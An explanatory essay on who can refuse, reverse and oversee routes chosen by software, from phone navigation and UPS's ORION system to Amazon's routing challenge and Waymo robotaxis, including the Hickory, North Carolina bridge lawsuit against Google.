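# From navigation advice to driverless fleets: who can refuse, reverse and oversee a route

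## What is handed over when a machine chooses the route

For most of the car's history, drivers chose which roads to take from memory, road signs or a paper map. Satellite navigation software now works out a route for them. In a robotaxi, a driverless vehicle for hire, software both chooses the route and drives it. The company that runs the robotaxis, called the operator, determines the software, the area the cars serve and the rules for choosing between roads. People hand over something different on each kind of trip, and the word "control" is too broad to describe the difference.

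A woman wants to get from her flat to the central railway station. She can take the ring road, which is longer but usually faster, or go through the middle of town. Roadworks have closed a lane of the ring road this week, which she knows because she sat in the queue yesterday.

Suppose she drives herself, using her phone for directions. The phone directs her onto the ring road, but she drives past the turning. She doesn't need anyone's agreement to do this, and the software works out a new path from where she is. The phone gave her route advice, a suggested path that a human driver may follow or ignore.

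Suppose she takes a taxi instead. The driver heads for the ring road, and she mentions the roadworks. He may change his mind, or he may keep going because he has heard that the police have shut the main street for a parade. She has handed over the driving, and he now decides whether to act on her objection, but she can still easily raise it and hear his reason.

In a robotaxi, she sets the station as her destination and the car heads for the ring road. She can probably change the destination or ask the car to stop, depending on the controls the company offers. But she has no driver to tell about the roadworks, and the operator's software keeps choosing the roads.

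She steers in neither the taxi nor the robotaxi, so steering can't explain why her position differs so much between the two.

### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Engineers have a vocabulary for this, which goes back to a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. The version in common use is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that most people in the field call J3016. It comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for the vehicle industries.

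Following Michon, it divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is trip planning, which includes deciding whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which roads to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding when to overtake, changing lanes, choosing a speed and checking the mirrors. Operational effort is split-second steering, braking and accelerating, most of which a practised driver does without thinking. On the way to the station, choosing the ring road is strategic, moving into the exit lane is tactical, and making small corrections to stay in that lane is operational.

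SAE International defines the dynamic driving task as the tactical and operational parts of driving, excluding the strategic part. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

The definition matters beyond engineering because regulators have borrowed it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles in the state, rewrote its rules in 2026. The definitions in its *Order to Adopt* follow J3016 almost word for word. The dynamic driving task covers all the real-time operational and tactical functions of driving in traffic, "excluding the strategic functions such as trip scheduling, selection of destinations and waypoints". (A waypoint is a place the vehicle must pass on its way.) In Europe, FAME's *Dynamic driving task* (2025), an entry in a shared taxonomy of automated mobility,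 calls the same exclusion the "current consensus".

A car can drive itself completely, as engineers and regulators use the phrase, whether a person picks every road or only the destination. SAE International's levels of automation don't distinguish between these cases. A system's level, from 0 to 5, depends on whether it handles steering or speed, whether it handles both at once, whether it also watches for and responds to other things on the road, whether it can cope by itself when something fails, and whether it works only under limited conditions. None of these criteria concerns the route, so knowing that a robotaxi is "Level 4" (it needs no human backup, but only within set conditions) doesn't tell us who chose its roads.

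The standard's wording may change, since its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is already catalogued as "to be revised". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how end users, vehicle manufacturers and policymakers use J3016 and found that the topics it addresses don't match the ones those groups need. It also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to write. The next edition could reasonably address who chooses the route.

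### Who chooses the path

The exclusion names "destinations and waypoints" but not the path between them. J3016 nevertheless places the choice of path outside the dynamic driving task. SAE International lists the "best routes to take" under strategic effort, and in a separate passage it groups "how to get there" with whether, when and where to go. It excludes all of these because the user determines them, even when navigation software does part of the work.

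SAE International uses "user" for five human roles, including the passenger and the dispatcher, who puts driverless vehicles into service. It says that in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may also take over timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, for purposes defined by "the user", meaning the dispatcher or the dispatching company. It also lists "trip route selection", in the same item as payment, among the things a fleet's managers may do. In a robotaxi, then, the user who determines the route is most naturally the operator.

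The examples in J3016 are less uniform than that. In one, a campus shuttle follows a specific route set by the dispatcher. In another, the dispatcher specifies the roads a delivery vehicle may use, "but not necessarily routes", so the software decides how to combine them. In a third, a person types in a destination and the car navigates there. Some of the choice can also be made long before any trip, because the manufacturer decides under what conditions and in which places a system may work. In one example, a truck may operate only in a sea port and on the particular roads from there to a distribution centre 30 miles away, so its designers have chosen its path in advance.

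J3016 therefore somewhat favours the operator, but it gives the operator no right to choose the route, because it is a voluntary document that only describes arrangements. An operator that let passengers choose their own route would be equally consistent with it.

California's rules are binding, so their definition of a passenger carries more weight. The California DMV defines a passenger as an occupant who has no role in operating the vehicle while the autonomous technology is engaged. She may summon the vehicle or enter a destination, but she does not engage the technology or monitor, drive or operate the vehicle. The definition doesn't mention choosing the route. If "operate" has the meaning SAE International gives it, which covers only tactical and operational work, she could choose the route and still be a passenger, though the definition doesn't entitle her to choose it.

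The same definitions mention routes elsewhere, mostly where public bodies can change them. A local agency or the state transport department can establish a detour around a closed street. The highway patrol can set a temporary alternate route in an emergency, and emergency officials can name an area that a fleet must leave or avoid. These powers are for when something has gone wrong. For an ordinary ride, California's definitions don't assign the choice of route to anyone, and in practice whoever runs the routing software makes it.

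### From suggesting to acting alone

The strategic, tactical and operational categories sort decisions by subject but don't show how much of a given decision the machine makes. To describe that, researchers still use a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the pair proposed the scale to counter the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but providing guidance had not been the original paper's aim.

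*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints a simplified version with ten levels. For routes, the relevant levels start at 4, where the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and acts if there is no veto. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether it tells the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

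Phone navigation is clearly level 4. Inagaki illustrates that level with an aircraft collision-avoidance system that orders a pilot to climb. The pilot is supposed to begin within five seconds but may disregard the order when certain that it is wrong. Advice can therefore be phrased as a command and carry a deadline, as it does when a phone announces a turn 200 metres ahead.

The scale ranks computers, so a taxi driver doesn't fit it properly. If we treat him as the computer, he is at level 5 when he asks "ring road all right?" and at level 6 when he announces the ring road and takes it unless the passenger objects. Drivers move between the two levels within a single trip. If the driver is following a phone, the phone is at level 4 in relation to him.

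The robotaxi's level of automation differs between the destination and the path. The woman chose the station, with at most some suggestions from the app, so for the destination she is near the bottom of the scale. For the path, the car is at level 7 or above, because it takes the ring road and she can only watch it do so, if there is a map on a screen. A single level for the whole trip would hide this difference. Inagaki describes a refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who split a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and let each part have its own level. On that view, the phone already automates nearly all of the gathering and analysis, and leaves the driver to decide and turn the wheel. The robotaxi's software does all four for the path.

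The scale is weaker for fleets because it refers to "the human" as if there were only one. A robotaxi trip involves at least a passenger and the operator's staff, and an engineer who edits a routing rule shapes the next day's trips before anyone books them. The phrase "human in the loop" (a person who must act or consent before a decision takes effect) therefore means little unless one specifies which human and which decision. Level 5 puts a person in the loop, but Level 6 strictly does not, because the machine proceeds unless someone objects.

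### Four questions about a route

Two properties decide how much a bad route costs and who can do something about it. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo a decision, and if so who, how fast and at what cost. Oversight is the ability to see a decision, judge it and have it corrected. Both become concrete as four questions:

- Who can refuse the route?
- How soon does a refusal take effect?
- Who can see why the driver or the software chose it?
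- Who can undo an error, and for how many vehicles?

The woman can refuse the phone's route by leaving it at the next junction. She can easily reverse the choice but has little oversight of it, because she sees the line on the map but not the calculation behind it. Leaving the route corrects the error only for her own car. If the map is wrong, the next driver gets the same bad advice until the map's publisher corrects it.

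A taxi passenger who wants to refuse a route has to tell the driver, which takes a few seconds and may lead to an argument. But she can ask him why he chose it. If he makes a mistake, it affects only his taxi.

In a robotaxi, a refusal may not take effect immediately. Systems that assist a driver, at Levels 1 and 2, disengage as soon as the driver asks, but SAE International allows systems at Levels 4 and 5 to delay. Its examples are reasonable: a car halfway round a tight curve, or a car in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage safely. But the delay means that the system partly controls when a refusal takes effect. A flawed routing rule can also send every car in the fleet to the same queue on the ring road. Passengers can't fix the rule, however many of them notice the problem, but the operator can fix it for all the cars at once. Central control therefore makes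 the error larger and the correction quicker, and which effect is greater depends on how soon the operator finds out.

### Changing the goal, stopping the trip, choosing the path

When a company or a regulator says that passengers "stay in control", it may mean any of three powers, and a passenger can have one without the others. Michon's scheme doesn't separate them well, because it puts the choice of destination and the choice of route at the same strategic level. *The analysis of driving behaviour*, by Griep and Oppe, is more useful here because it treats these choices as separate levels, with manoeuvres and vehicle operation below them.

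Changing the goal means naming a different destination. California's definition lets a passenger enter one but doesn't cover whether she may change it during the trip. If the operator allows this, she can use it to choose the path, though clumsily. The woman could enter a café on the main street and, once there, enter the station, but the software would still pick the road to the café.

Stopping a trip is different from controlling its route, though people readily confuse the two, perhaps because stopping feels so final. For vehicles without driving controls, SAE International envisages something like an emergency lever. When a passenger pulls it, the car either reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as standing on the hard shoulder, or halts in its lane. The lever lets her reject a route along the ring road, but it leaves her at the roadside, still needing to reach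 her destination.

Choosing the path means taking different roads to the same destination without ending the trip. The woman with the phone can do this herself, and in the taxi she can usually do it by asking the driver. In the robotaxi, this is the power she gives up, unless the operator chooses to offer it. Whether that loss is important is a question for theories of "meaningful human control", and a passenger who planned to sleep through the trip may not care. When roadworks completely block a driverless car, a remote assistant, who advises the car from elsewhere without driving it, can still give it a new path around them. SAE International excludes choosing the destination from the assistant's role, so the assistant's powers are almost the reverse of the passenger's.

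## Satellite navigation: advice the driver can ignore

The woman who drove past the turning for the ring road had a new route on her phone within seconds. Drivers lose little by refusing a route because of the way a navigation app computes it.

### From a map to a route

The app's software works on a road graph, which is a set of junctions joined by links. Each link is a stretch of road between two junctions, stored with its length, the direction in which cars may use it and any banned turns at the end. A two-way street is a pair of links. The software treats a bridge like any other link, and can send cars over it as long as the map's publisher leaves it in the graph.

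The software then predicts a travel time for every link. It starts with past speeds on that road at that hour and adjusts the estimate using positions sent by phones already on the road. On a long trip, the prediction must be for the time when the car will reach the link, which may be an hour away.

The last step is to find the path with the smallest total time. Many methods for this descend from an algorithm that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. A toy version of the woman's trip has four points: her flat, the slip road onto the ring road, the top of the main street, and the station. Driving from the flat takes 4 minutes to the slip road and 3 minutes to the top of the main street. The station is another 9 minutes from the slip road, or 14 minutes from the top of the main street.

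The algorithm always moves to the nearest point it hasn't yet checked. That is the main street, which puts the station at 3 + 14 = 17 minutes. The slip road is next, at 4 minutes, and cuts the station's time to 4 + 9 = 13. The station is now the nearest point left, so the search ends. It can stop there because no road takes less than zero minutes to drive, so a detour through a point further away can't bring the total below 13. Real road graphs have millions of links, so providers typically work out shortcuts between major junctions in advance to keep the search fast.

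Suppose the closed lane on the ring road adds 6 minutes, so the ring road now takes 19 minutes and the main street is 2 minutes faster. If the closure hasn't reached the data, the app still shows 13 minutes for the ring road and recommends it. The advice is wrong even though the search worked correctly, because the search doesn't correct mistakes in the graph or the predicted times.

When she drives past the slip road, the phone's satellite position no longer matches the suggested route. The software searches for a new route from where she is to the same destination, and at the top of the main street it estimates 14 minutes. By the app's figures she has lost 4 minutes, though she has actually gained 2. The app may propose a U-turn if going back still looks quicker, and she can ignore that as well.

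Refusal isn't always this easy. A driver on a motorway has to wait for the next exit, and at a complicated junction she may have only a second or two to decide. But those limits come from the road, and nobody can make her follow the route unless her employer requires it.

### How often drivers follow the advice

It's hard to measure how often drivers ignore a suggested route. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher needs to know which route the app suggested, which route the driver took, and whether the driver was following the guidance at all. Logs of satellite positions show only the route taken. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) points out that researchers in several earlier studies relied on such logs and didn't know which route the drivers had intended to take, or whether they had begun by following the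 navigation system that recorded them. A driver who took a slower road may have rejected the advice or may never have looked at it.

*Exploring Factors* describes a web survey in which the factor drivers most often said they considered was whether a route was the fastest. Yet when asked to pick a route home from work on a mock-up of a navigation screen, 49.1% chose the fuel-efficient one. This isn't a compliance rate, because respondents weren't running late or paying for petrol. It does suggest that drivers' stated preferences are a poor guide to their choices, and that an app that defaults to the fastest route may not offer what many of its users want. It also suggests that a small promised time saving won't persuade many drivers. A minute or two is probably within the error of the forecast anyway.

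There is better evidence on why drivers refuse navigation advice than on how often they do. The oldest explanation is that they already know the area. *Driving with Guidance* (2023), a paper on how drivers weigh the usefulness of navigation against their privacy, cites the transport researcher Bonsall's finding that people comply less in areas they know well. Bonsall's work goes back to the early 1990s, when few cars had route guidance and researchers relied heavily on simulators. Drivers in a simulator don't risk arriving late, so compliance rates from that period would be of little use for estimating how often drivers with phones comply today.

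The link with familiarity is more believable than any such rate, because other work supports it. *Driving with Guidance* reviews studies which found that frequent drivers use navigation to supplement what they already know. Drivers who know an area have clear preferences between routes and are more flexible about diverting on the way, but they still welcome news of disruptions, so they seem to want the app's information more than its instructions.

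*Exploring Factors* discusses work by Brown and Laurier, who collected video of people using satellite navigation on everyday drives and found cases in which drivers didn't follow it. Brown and Laurier argue that using these devices is a skill, because drivers must cope with overcomplicated routes, needless or badly timed instructions, and errors in the map or the sensors. Users' past experience with an app, including its errors, also strongly affects how much they trust it.

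All of these reasons for refusing depend on the driver knowing, or at least suspecting, something that is missing from the app's data. Drivers in an unfamiliar area rely on the advice most and are least able to check it.

### The bridge in Hickory

Philip Paxson was in that position on the night of 30 September 2022. A medical device salesman and father of two, he had stayed behind to help clean up after his daughter's ninth birthday party at a friend's house in Hickory, North Carolina. He had never been to the house, and he used Google Maps to find his way home, a ten-minute drive of about 4.3 miles.

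The route crossed a small bridge over Snow Creek. A large section of the bridge had collapsed in 2013 and nobody had repaired it, but the map still showed a passable road. It was raining, it was about eleven at night and the road had no lights. His Jeep went off the broken edge and fell about 20 feet into the creek, where he drowned.

Much of this account comes from the lawsuit his widow, Alicia Paxson, filed on 19 September 2023, and no court has tested it. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, 2023), an announcement by her law firm, places the accident shortly after the family moved to Hickory. The complaint dates the move to the summer of 2020, two years before the accident. If the complaint is right, Paxson had time to get to know the town, but that didn't help him on a road he had no reason to use.

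He could have refused the route at every junction, but he had no reason to unless he knew about the bridge or saw a warning in time. Barricades normally kept drivers off the bridge, but they were missing that night because vandals had damaged them and someone had taken them away, according to the State Highway Patrol, as Mahoning Matters reported.

Other people knew about the bridge and, according to the lawsuit, tried to tell Google. On 22 September 2020 a Hickory resident used "Suggest an edit", which lets anyone propose a correction to Google Maps, to report that the bridge had washed away. Google emailed to thank her and said her report was "in review". She tried again on 11 November and got the same status. According to the lawsuit, others also reported the problem, and at least one message to Google included a news article about the danger.

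Corrections were still slow to take effect after the death. Paxson's lawyers submitted the correction on 10 October 2022, and Google replied that it had published the update. Yet on 6 April 2023, according to the complaint, the app was still directing drivers from the party to the Paxsons' home over the missing bridge.

SFGATE, a San Francisco news site whose report Hiru News republished, checked the route on a Thursday afternoon after the lawsuit became public. Google Maps still offered a route over the bridge, but by 5 p.m. Pacific time it appeared to have stopped. Google didn't answer SFGATE's questions about why the road had still looked open or what had happened to the earlier reports. The correction seems connected to the publicity. If the complaint's dates are right, residents had reported the problem about three years earlier.

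The lawsuit accuses Google and its parent company, Alphabet, of negligence, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Its first argument is that a company that directs people along roads has a duty to review reports of hazards and update its maps promptly. Its second, which doesn't depend on residents' reports, is that Google's own traffic data should have shown that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013.

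Besides Google, Alicia Paxson is suing two companies and a businessman who, she says, owned or controlled the bridge and the surrounding land and should have repaired or blocked the bridge. This may be hard to prove, because the State Patrol said that no local or state body maintained the bridge and that the original developer's company had dissolved (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2023). The map was one of several safeguards that failed, and a solid barrier would probably have saved Philip Paxson whatever his phone displayed.

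A Google spokesman expressed sympathy for the family and said the company aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit (Gilbert, 2023, *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow*). He neither accepted nor disputed the claim that Google had received warnings. No ruling, settlement or trial appears to have been reported since.

If the case reaches trial, Paxson's freedom to ignore the app could count against his family. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching note on the case, discusses the defence of contributory negligence. In North Carolina, a person whose own carelessness contributed to an injury can generally recover nothing, even if the other side was mostly to blame. Google could argue that a careful driver watches the road and stops when it ends. The accusation of gross negligence is important partly because contributory negligence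 generally doesn't defeat such a claim.

On the facts alleged, the argument looks weak, because a driver who can turn the wheel doesn't necessarily know when to turn it. On an unlit road in the rain, with no barricade, Paxson had little chance of realizing in time that he needed to turn.

### Who notices a bad route

The same faulty link may appear in hundreds of drivers' directions, but each driver looks at the road before acting on it. The death in Hickory can obscure this safeguard. The Paxsons' lawyers say that other motorists at the bridge narrowly avoided the same accident. Those drivers were safe because they turned back, but doing so did not correct the map.

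The same thing happened in Wingate, another North Carolina town, though with less at stake for the drivers. WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* reported that Google Maps was directing vehicles up a gravel road whose entrance sign marked it as private and a dead end. A resident said videos showed emergency vehicles driving up it and turning back. One ambulance kept reaching the dead end until residents got the driver to follow them. Neighbours had repeatedly tried to get the road removed from the app's routes. When the station's reporter tested the app, it still used that road and a second private one across a farm.

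The provider can tell that a driver has turned back even if the driver doesn't report it. While the app is guiding a car, the provider can compare the route it suggested with the route the car takes, which researchers with only satellite logs can't do. It still doesn't know why a driver left the route, and a single car may be stopping for petrol. But if many cars turn round at the same spot, a problem with the road is by far the most likely explanation.

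An absence of cars is harder to interpret, because a link can be empty simply because few drivers need it. The bridge in Hickory served a housing development, where the app may have sent few people in any month. But if the lawsuit is right that nobody drove across the bridge for nine years, that is hard to attribute to low demand, particularly when written reports of a collapse were waiting for review.

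Google has a reason to check corrections before publishing them. Anyone can suggest an edit, so a prankster, or a resident tired of through traffic, could get an open road marked as closed. Checking could easily justify a delay of some days, but not three years. In the meantime, the app could have marked the bridge as "reported closed, not yet confirmed", which would have given drivers who didn't know the area a reason to slow down or go another way.

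Paxson could see the route on his phone but not the reports about it, and he could not know that other drivers had turned back. Only Google could combine the residents' warnings with data on its users' movements, or correct the map for everyone. When it did correct the map, the change seems to have taken no more than an afternoon.

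## Delivery drivers who follow a company's route

A driver using a phone for directions can leave the suggested route without explaining why to anyone. A delivery driver can leave his route too, because he controls the steering wheel, but his employer may ask why. The employer's software also decides the order in which he visits about 140 addresses, a choice that a phone usually leaves to the driver.

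The best-documented system of this kind is ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), which gives each driver at UPS, the American parcel company, a sequence of stops for the day. The fullest account is *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017). All five authors worked for UPS, so they know the engineering well and have an interest in making it look good, but they are frank about what went wrong.

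### What ORION optimises

Before ORION, UPS engineers drew up a "base route" for each area, a continuous path through all its streets that stayed in use for two years or more. Drivers followed it roughly. Many streets had no parcels on a given day, so UPS taught drivers to use their judgement to adjust the route.

The first version of ORION did not use the base route and searched for the cheapest sequence that met the promised delivery times. After several months of testing the routes in a car, a team concluded that van drivers couldn't use them. The order changed from day to day and did not match how the van was loaded, so drivers would have had to hunt for parcels. Businesses that expected a morning delivery and an afternoon collection would have got their deliveries near the end of the day. The map also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months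 to prove the idea or shut the project down.

UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. The team spent months building routes by hand, starting with a single one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and then put the base route back into the calculation. The revised software looks for the sequence with the lowest total of four costs:

total cost = travel + waiting + lateness + departures from the usual order

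Travel covers the driver's time and mileage. Waiting applies when he reaches a customer before the agreed hours, and lateness when he arrives after them. The last penalty keeps the route familiar. Suppose a shop has usually been between the third and the tenth stop. Putting it twelfth is two places too late, so the software adds two units of penalty. It can still make the change if that saves more than the penalty adds. The engineers also raised the penalty for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both are likely to cause accidents.

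A driver can't easily check a calculation like this from his seat. *At UPS, the Algorithm Is Increasingly the Driver* (Low, 2015), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report by Steven Rosenbush and Laura Stevens, follows one day's plan for Tim Ahn, a driver in Pennsylvania. A customer due a parcel at 1.25 p.m. asked for it between 11 and 1. ORION found a new sequence that added 1.39 miles and cost UPS $1.99. When the software sends Ahn past a house and back to it later, the reason may be a saving of about that size or an error in the map.

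### Rollout and savings

ORION started with 21 drivers in 2008. Holland and colleagues put the number at 268 in 2011, 7,150 in 2013 and 38,456 in 2015, and UPS expected to reach all 55,000 of its American drivers by the end of 2016. About 700 people worked on the rollout full time, and each route took about six days to prepare. According to the version that Low reposted, trainers spent the first day correcting the map with the driver's help. On the fourth and fifth days they rode with him to find out what ORION was getting wrong.

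UPS estimated that the system cost $295 million to develop and deploy and had saved $320 million by December 2015. At full deployment, UPS expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year by driving 100 million fewer miles. That is about 7 miles per driver per day, assuming 55,000 drivers and 250 working days a year. BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study by a sustainability organisation that interviewed UPS staff, gives a similar reduction of six to eight miles.

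These numbers agree with one another, but they all come from UPS. A finance group with no stake in the project verified the savings, but this was not an outside audit. Some of the gain came from planners rather than drivers, because planners divided the parcels better once they could predict more accurately how long a van's deliveries would take.

### Measuring who follows the plan

UPS couldn't judge a new site by its savings within a few weeks, so it looked for earlier signs of success. One, according to BSR, was the percentage of time a driver followed the ORION route. At first, performance dropped sharply at some sites once the deployment team left. Managers there were still comparing drivers with their own past results instead of with the best available route.

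Holland and colleagues don't give an adherence rate. *Meet ORION* (2014), a notice from Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the drivers' union, gives a target of 85 percent "trace". This means that a driver keeps to ORION's order 85 percent of the time. TDU claimed that managers called in and harassed drivers who fell short or who drove more miles than ORION predicted. TDU was campaigning against the system, so its account of the meetings needs some caution.

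UPS described a milder arrangement, in which the handheld computer would offer Ahn both the ORION sequence and the older one. He could choose either, but would have to explain why if he declined ORION. Jack Levis, who ran the project, said in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that a human and the technology together do better than either alone. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can encourage drivers to use their judgement while a local manager counts how often they do.

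The company has good reasons to want drivers to follow the plan. Holland and colleagues say that, on average, ORION adjusts the base route better than drivers do. Levis estimated that saving one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year, and saving one minute was worth $14.6 million. Customers also receive estimated delivery times, so a driver who moves a stop from noon to four o'clock may miss a time he didn't know the customer had been given.

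Fairness between drivers also matters. If each driver chooses his own order of stops, a planner can't easily tell an overloaded route from one driven inefficiently, so a driver with too many parcels has trouble proving it. A shared method gives him evidence, provided it suits his streets.

Drivers' objections are mostly about those streets. TDU reported that ORION's routes had drivers delivering to both sides of a divided road they couldn't cross, and going the wrong way down a one-way street. Some drivers also need to unload bulky parcels early, or they can't move inside the van. One driver told the Wall Street Journal that ORION produced more left turns and more reversing, both of which UPS trains drivers to avoid. He said a colleague on a rural route saved more than 20 miles a day, but his own urban routes had grown longer. UPS had also reduced the number of routes and combined them during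 the same period, so ORION's sequencing may not explain all the extra miles.

Holland and colleagues accept part of this. They write that some drivers can do better than ORION, sometimes because its data are poor and sometimes because a person can make a judgement that a computer can't.

The union has since won limits on what UPS may do with the data. Its members ratified a new contract in August 2023 (Hadero and Ott, 2023, *UPS drivers are rolling in dough as union spikes the ball*). Under the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), UPS may not discipline an employee solely on information from GPS, telematics (data that a vehicle sends back to the company) or similar tracking. The earlier wording protected drivers only from dismissal. The new ban has an exception for dishonesty, meaning an intent to defraud the company. Teamsters (2023), a summary of the contract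 for members, does not mention this exception.

The clause restricts punishment but not measurement. A manager can still talk to a driver about his tracking data, and must do so before issuing a warning based on that data alone.

### The routes Amazon's drivers chose

Amazon's drivers also often departed from the routes that its planning software produced, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). In 2021 the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a competition, the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, that treated these departures as useful data. Entrants received a day's stops and had to predict the order in which an experienced driver had made them. The competition drew 229 teams, of which 48 qualified for the final round.

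*Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) describes a dataset of 6,112 driven routes in Austin, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and Seattle. For each stop, the dataset includes where the driver actually parked, the number and size of the parcels, and the time planned for delivering them.

A perfect prediction scored zero, and errors raised the score. The formula combined how far apart the predicted order placed stops that the driver made one after another with the travel time between stops that it mixed up. Swapping two houses on the same street therefore raised the score much less than sending the driver to the wrong neighbourhood.

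Amazon groups stops into small zones, and the order of the zones turned out to be the most important thing to get right. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) describes the method of one entrant, Team Permission Denied, which predicted the order of the zones first and then worked out a short path through each. Drivers mostly finished one zone before starting the next. The team calculated that if it had the right order of zones and the right order within each, ignoring drivers' returns to a zone would lose it only 0.009 points.

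William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won the top prize with a fairly conventional route optimiser. They found patterns in the past routes, turned them into rules and made the software penalise any sequence that broke them. UPS had done much the same in 2007 when it put the base route back into ORION. In both cases, accounting for drivers' habits improved the software's routes, either as plans or as predictions.

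The sequences don't show why drivers chose them. A driver who visits a block of flats early may want a parking space that will be gone by ten, need the caretaker to open a gate, or be trying to reach a ground-floor shop before it closes for lunch. He may also go early out of habit.

A good prediction also doesn't show that the driver was right. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) credits the challenge with trying to capture drivers' unwritten knowledge, but criticises it for leaving out the total cost of the route. The criticism is fair, because a model could win by copying an expensive detour that every driver in Boston liked.

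### What an override tells the planner

Suppose ORION sends a driver to a house beside a school just as the pupils are coming out. He goes elsewhere first and returns half an hour later. This is an override, an instruction or action that replaces the system's decision during the trip. It solves the problem for his van, but it is also evidence that the plan was wrong, and ORION may produce the same plan again tomorrow.

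UPS built a way to collect such evidence. Staff in the field could press a key to send a route's data, with a question or complaint, to the specialists who maintained the algorithm. The specialists analysed the route, replied, and used their findings to correct data and improve the software. Holland and colleagues write that a corrected map was available nationwide within 15 seconds. Google took far longer to correct its map of the bridge in Hickory, but UPS has an easier job because its reports come from its own staff.

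This only works if drivers are willing to depart from the plan openly. If managers count TDU's figure of 85 percent by stops, a driver with 140 stops can make 21 of them out of order before he misses the target. He will probably save those for serious problems and put up with the school traffic. His manager then sees a good score, and the planner gets no sign of trouble at the school. Drivers have the most reason to deviate, and run the greatest risk of a reprimand, on routes where the map is badly wrong, so a penalty would tend to suppress the reports that UPS most needs.

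That is inferred from incentives, not measured, but TDU's advice to drivers is consistent with it. TDU told drivers to "put the problem back on management and then work as directed" when ORION's instructions made no sense. A driver who does this follows a plan he believes is wrong, and it counts as a success in his adherence score. TDU also suggested noting the manager's order in the delivery record, where a planner could find it. It recommended a private logbook too, which would help the driver defend himself but wouldn't inform the planner.

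Even without the penalty, some overrides would reflect only a driver's preference for his old route. Asking for a reason helps to separate habit from knowledge, as long as the driver expects the answer to be used to correct the map rather than to penalize him. UPS could also look for stops where several drivers leave the planned sequence, much as a navigation provider can look for places where many cars turn round.

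ORION has changed since Holland and colleagues described it. In 2016 the order of stops was fixed once drivers left in the morning. Drivers saw only that order, although they could study the route on a map at a kiosk before setting off. UPS added turn-by-turn directions in 2019 and later announced that ORION would recalculate routes during the day as traffic and orders changed. By then it covered more than 66,000 routes in the United States, Canada and Europe. UPS said in a June 2026 release, *Proof Over Promises*, that it was embedding AI across planning, routing and execution.

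Recalculation should make an override less disruptive, because the driver no longer has to work from an outdated list. But it may also make the override easier to overlook, because nobody has to ask why he took a detour if the software fits the rest of the day around it.

### When there is no driver to object

Under the 2023 contract, UPS must give the union six months' notice before using driverless vans and must bargain over the effects on employees. Bargaining can protect jobs and pay, but the company would still need another way to find out about the school.

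A model trained on drivers' past choices, like the ones in Amazon's competition, would preserve some of what they knew. But it would go out of date as schools changed their hours and builders closed off loading bays, because no driver would be there to react and supply new examples.

The vehicle can record that a trip took 19 minutes instead of the predicted 13, or that it found nowhere to stop, but not how long the other road would have taken. To learn that, an operator could occasionally send a vehicle another way and compare the results, though this would deliberately make some trips slower. Customers and remote assistants can also report problems, but they will mostly hear about trips that went badly. A customer whose delivery arrives on time has no reason to complain that the vehicle took a needlessly slow road, whereas a driver who knew the area might have noticed.

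## What a robotaxi passenger can and cannot change

A San Francisco commuter who posts on TikTok as Alma expected her first Waymo ride to take 20 to 30 minutes. It took about an hour because the car used city streets instead of the freeway. In a video filmed from the back seat, she asked whether she could have changed the route but hadn't known how, according to InsideEVs' *‘Usually My Commute Is 20-30 Minutes’*.

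Nothing in Waymo's instructions to passengers suggests that Alma could have chosen a different route. Passengers can change their destination and ask the car to stop, but Waymo's software picks the roads. A delivery driver stuck in the same traffic could have turned off and explained the decision to a manager afterwards. Alma had no driver to ask, and Waymo forbids passengers to sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel or pedals.

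### Changing the destination or adding a stop

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) gives the fullest account of what passengers can do. The company sent the letter, including an updated safety plan, to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises commercial passenger services in the state. A passenger can change her drop-off point during the ride, in the app or on the car's screen, even after the car has arrived. If she wants to get out a little further along, perhaps because the kerb is badly lit, she can tap "Pull ahead". The screen shows the next place where the car may stop, and she accepts it or cancels.

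California's definition of a passenger does not settle whether passengers may change their destination mid-trip, but Waymo allows it within limits. Waymo says its cars choose the pick-up and drop-off points they can navigate best. Passengers can select another suggested point or move the marker on a map, but they may still have to walk the last stretch.

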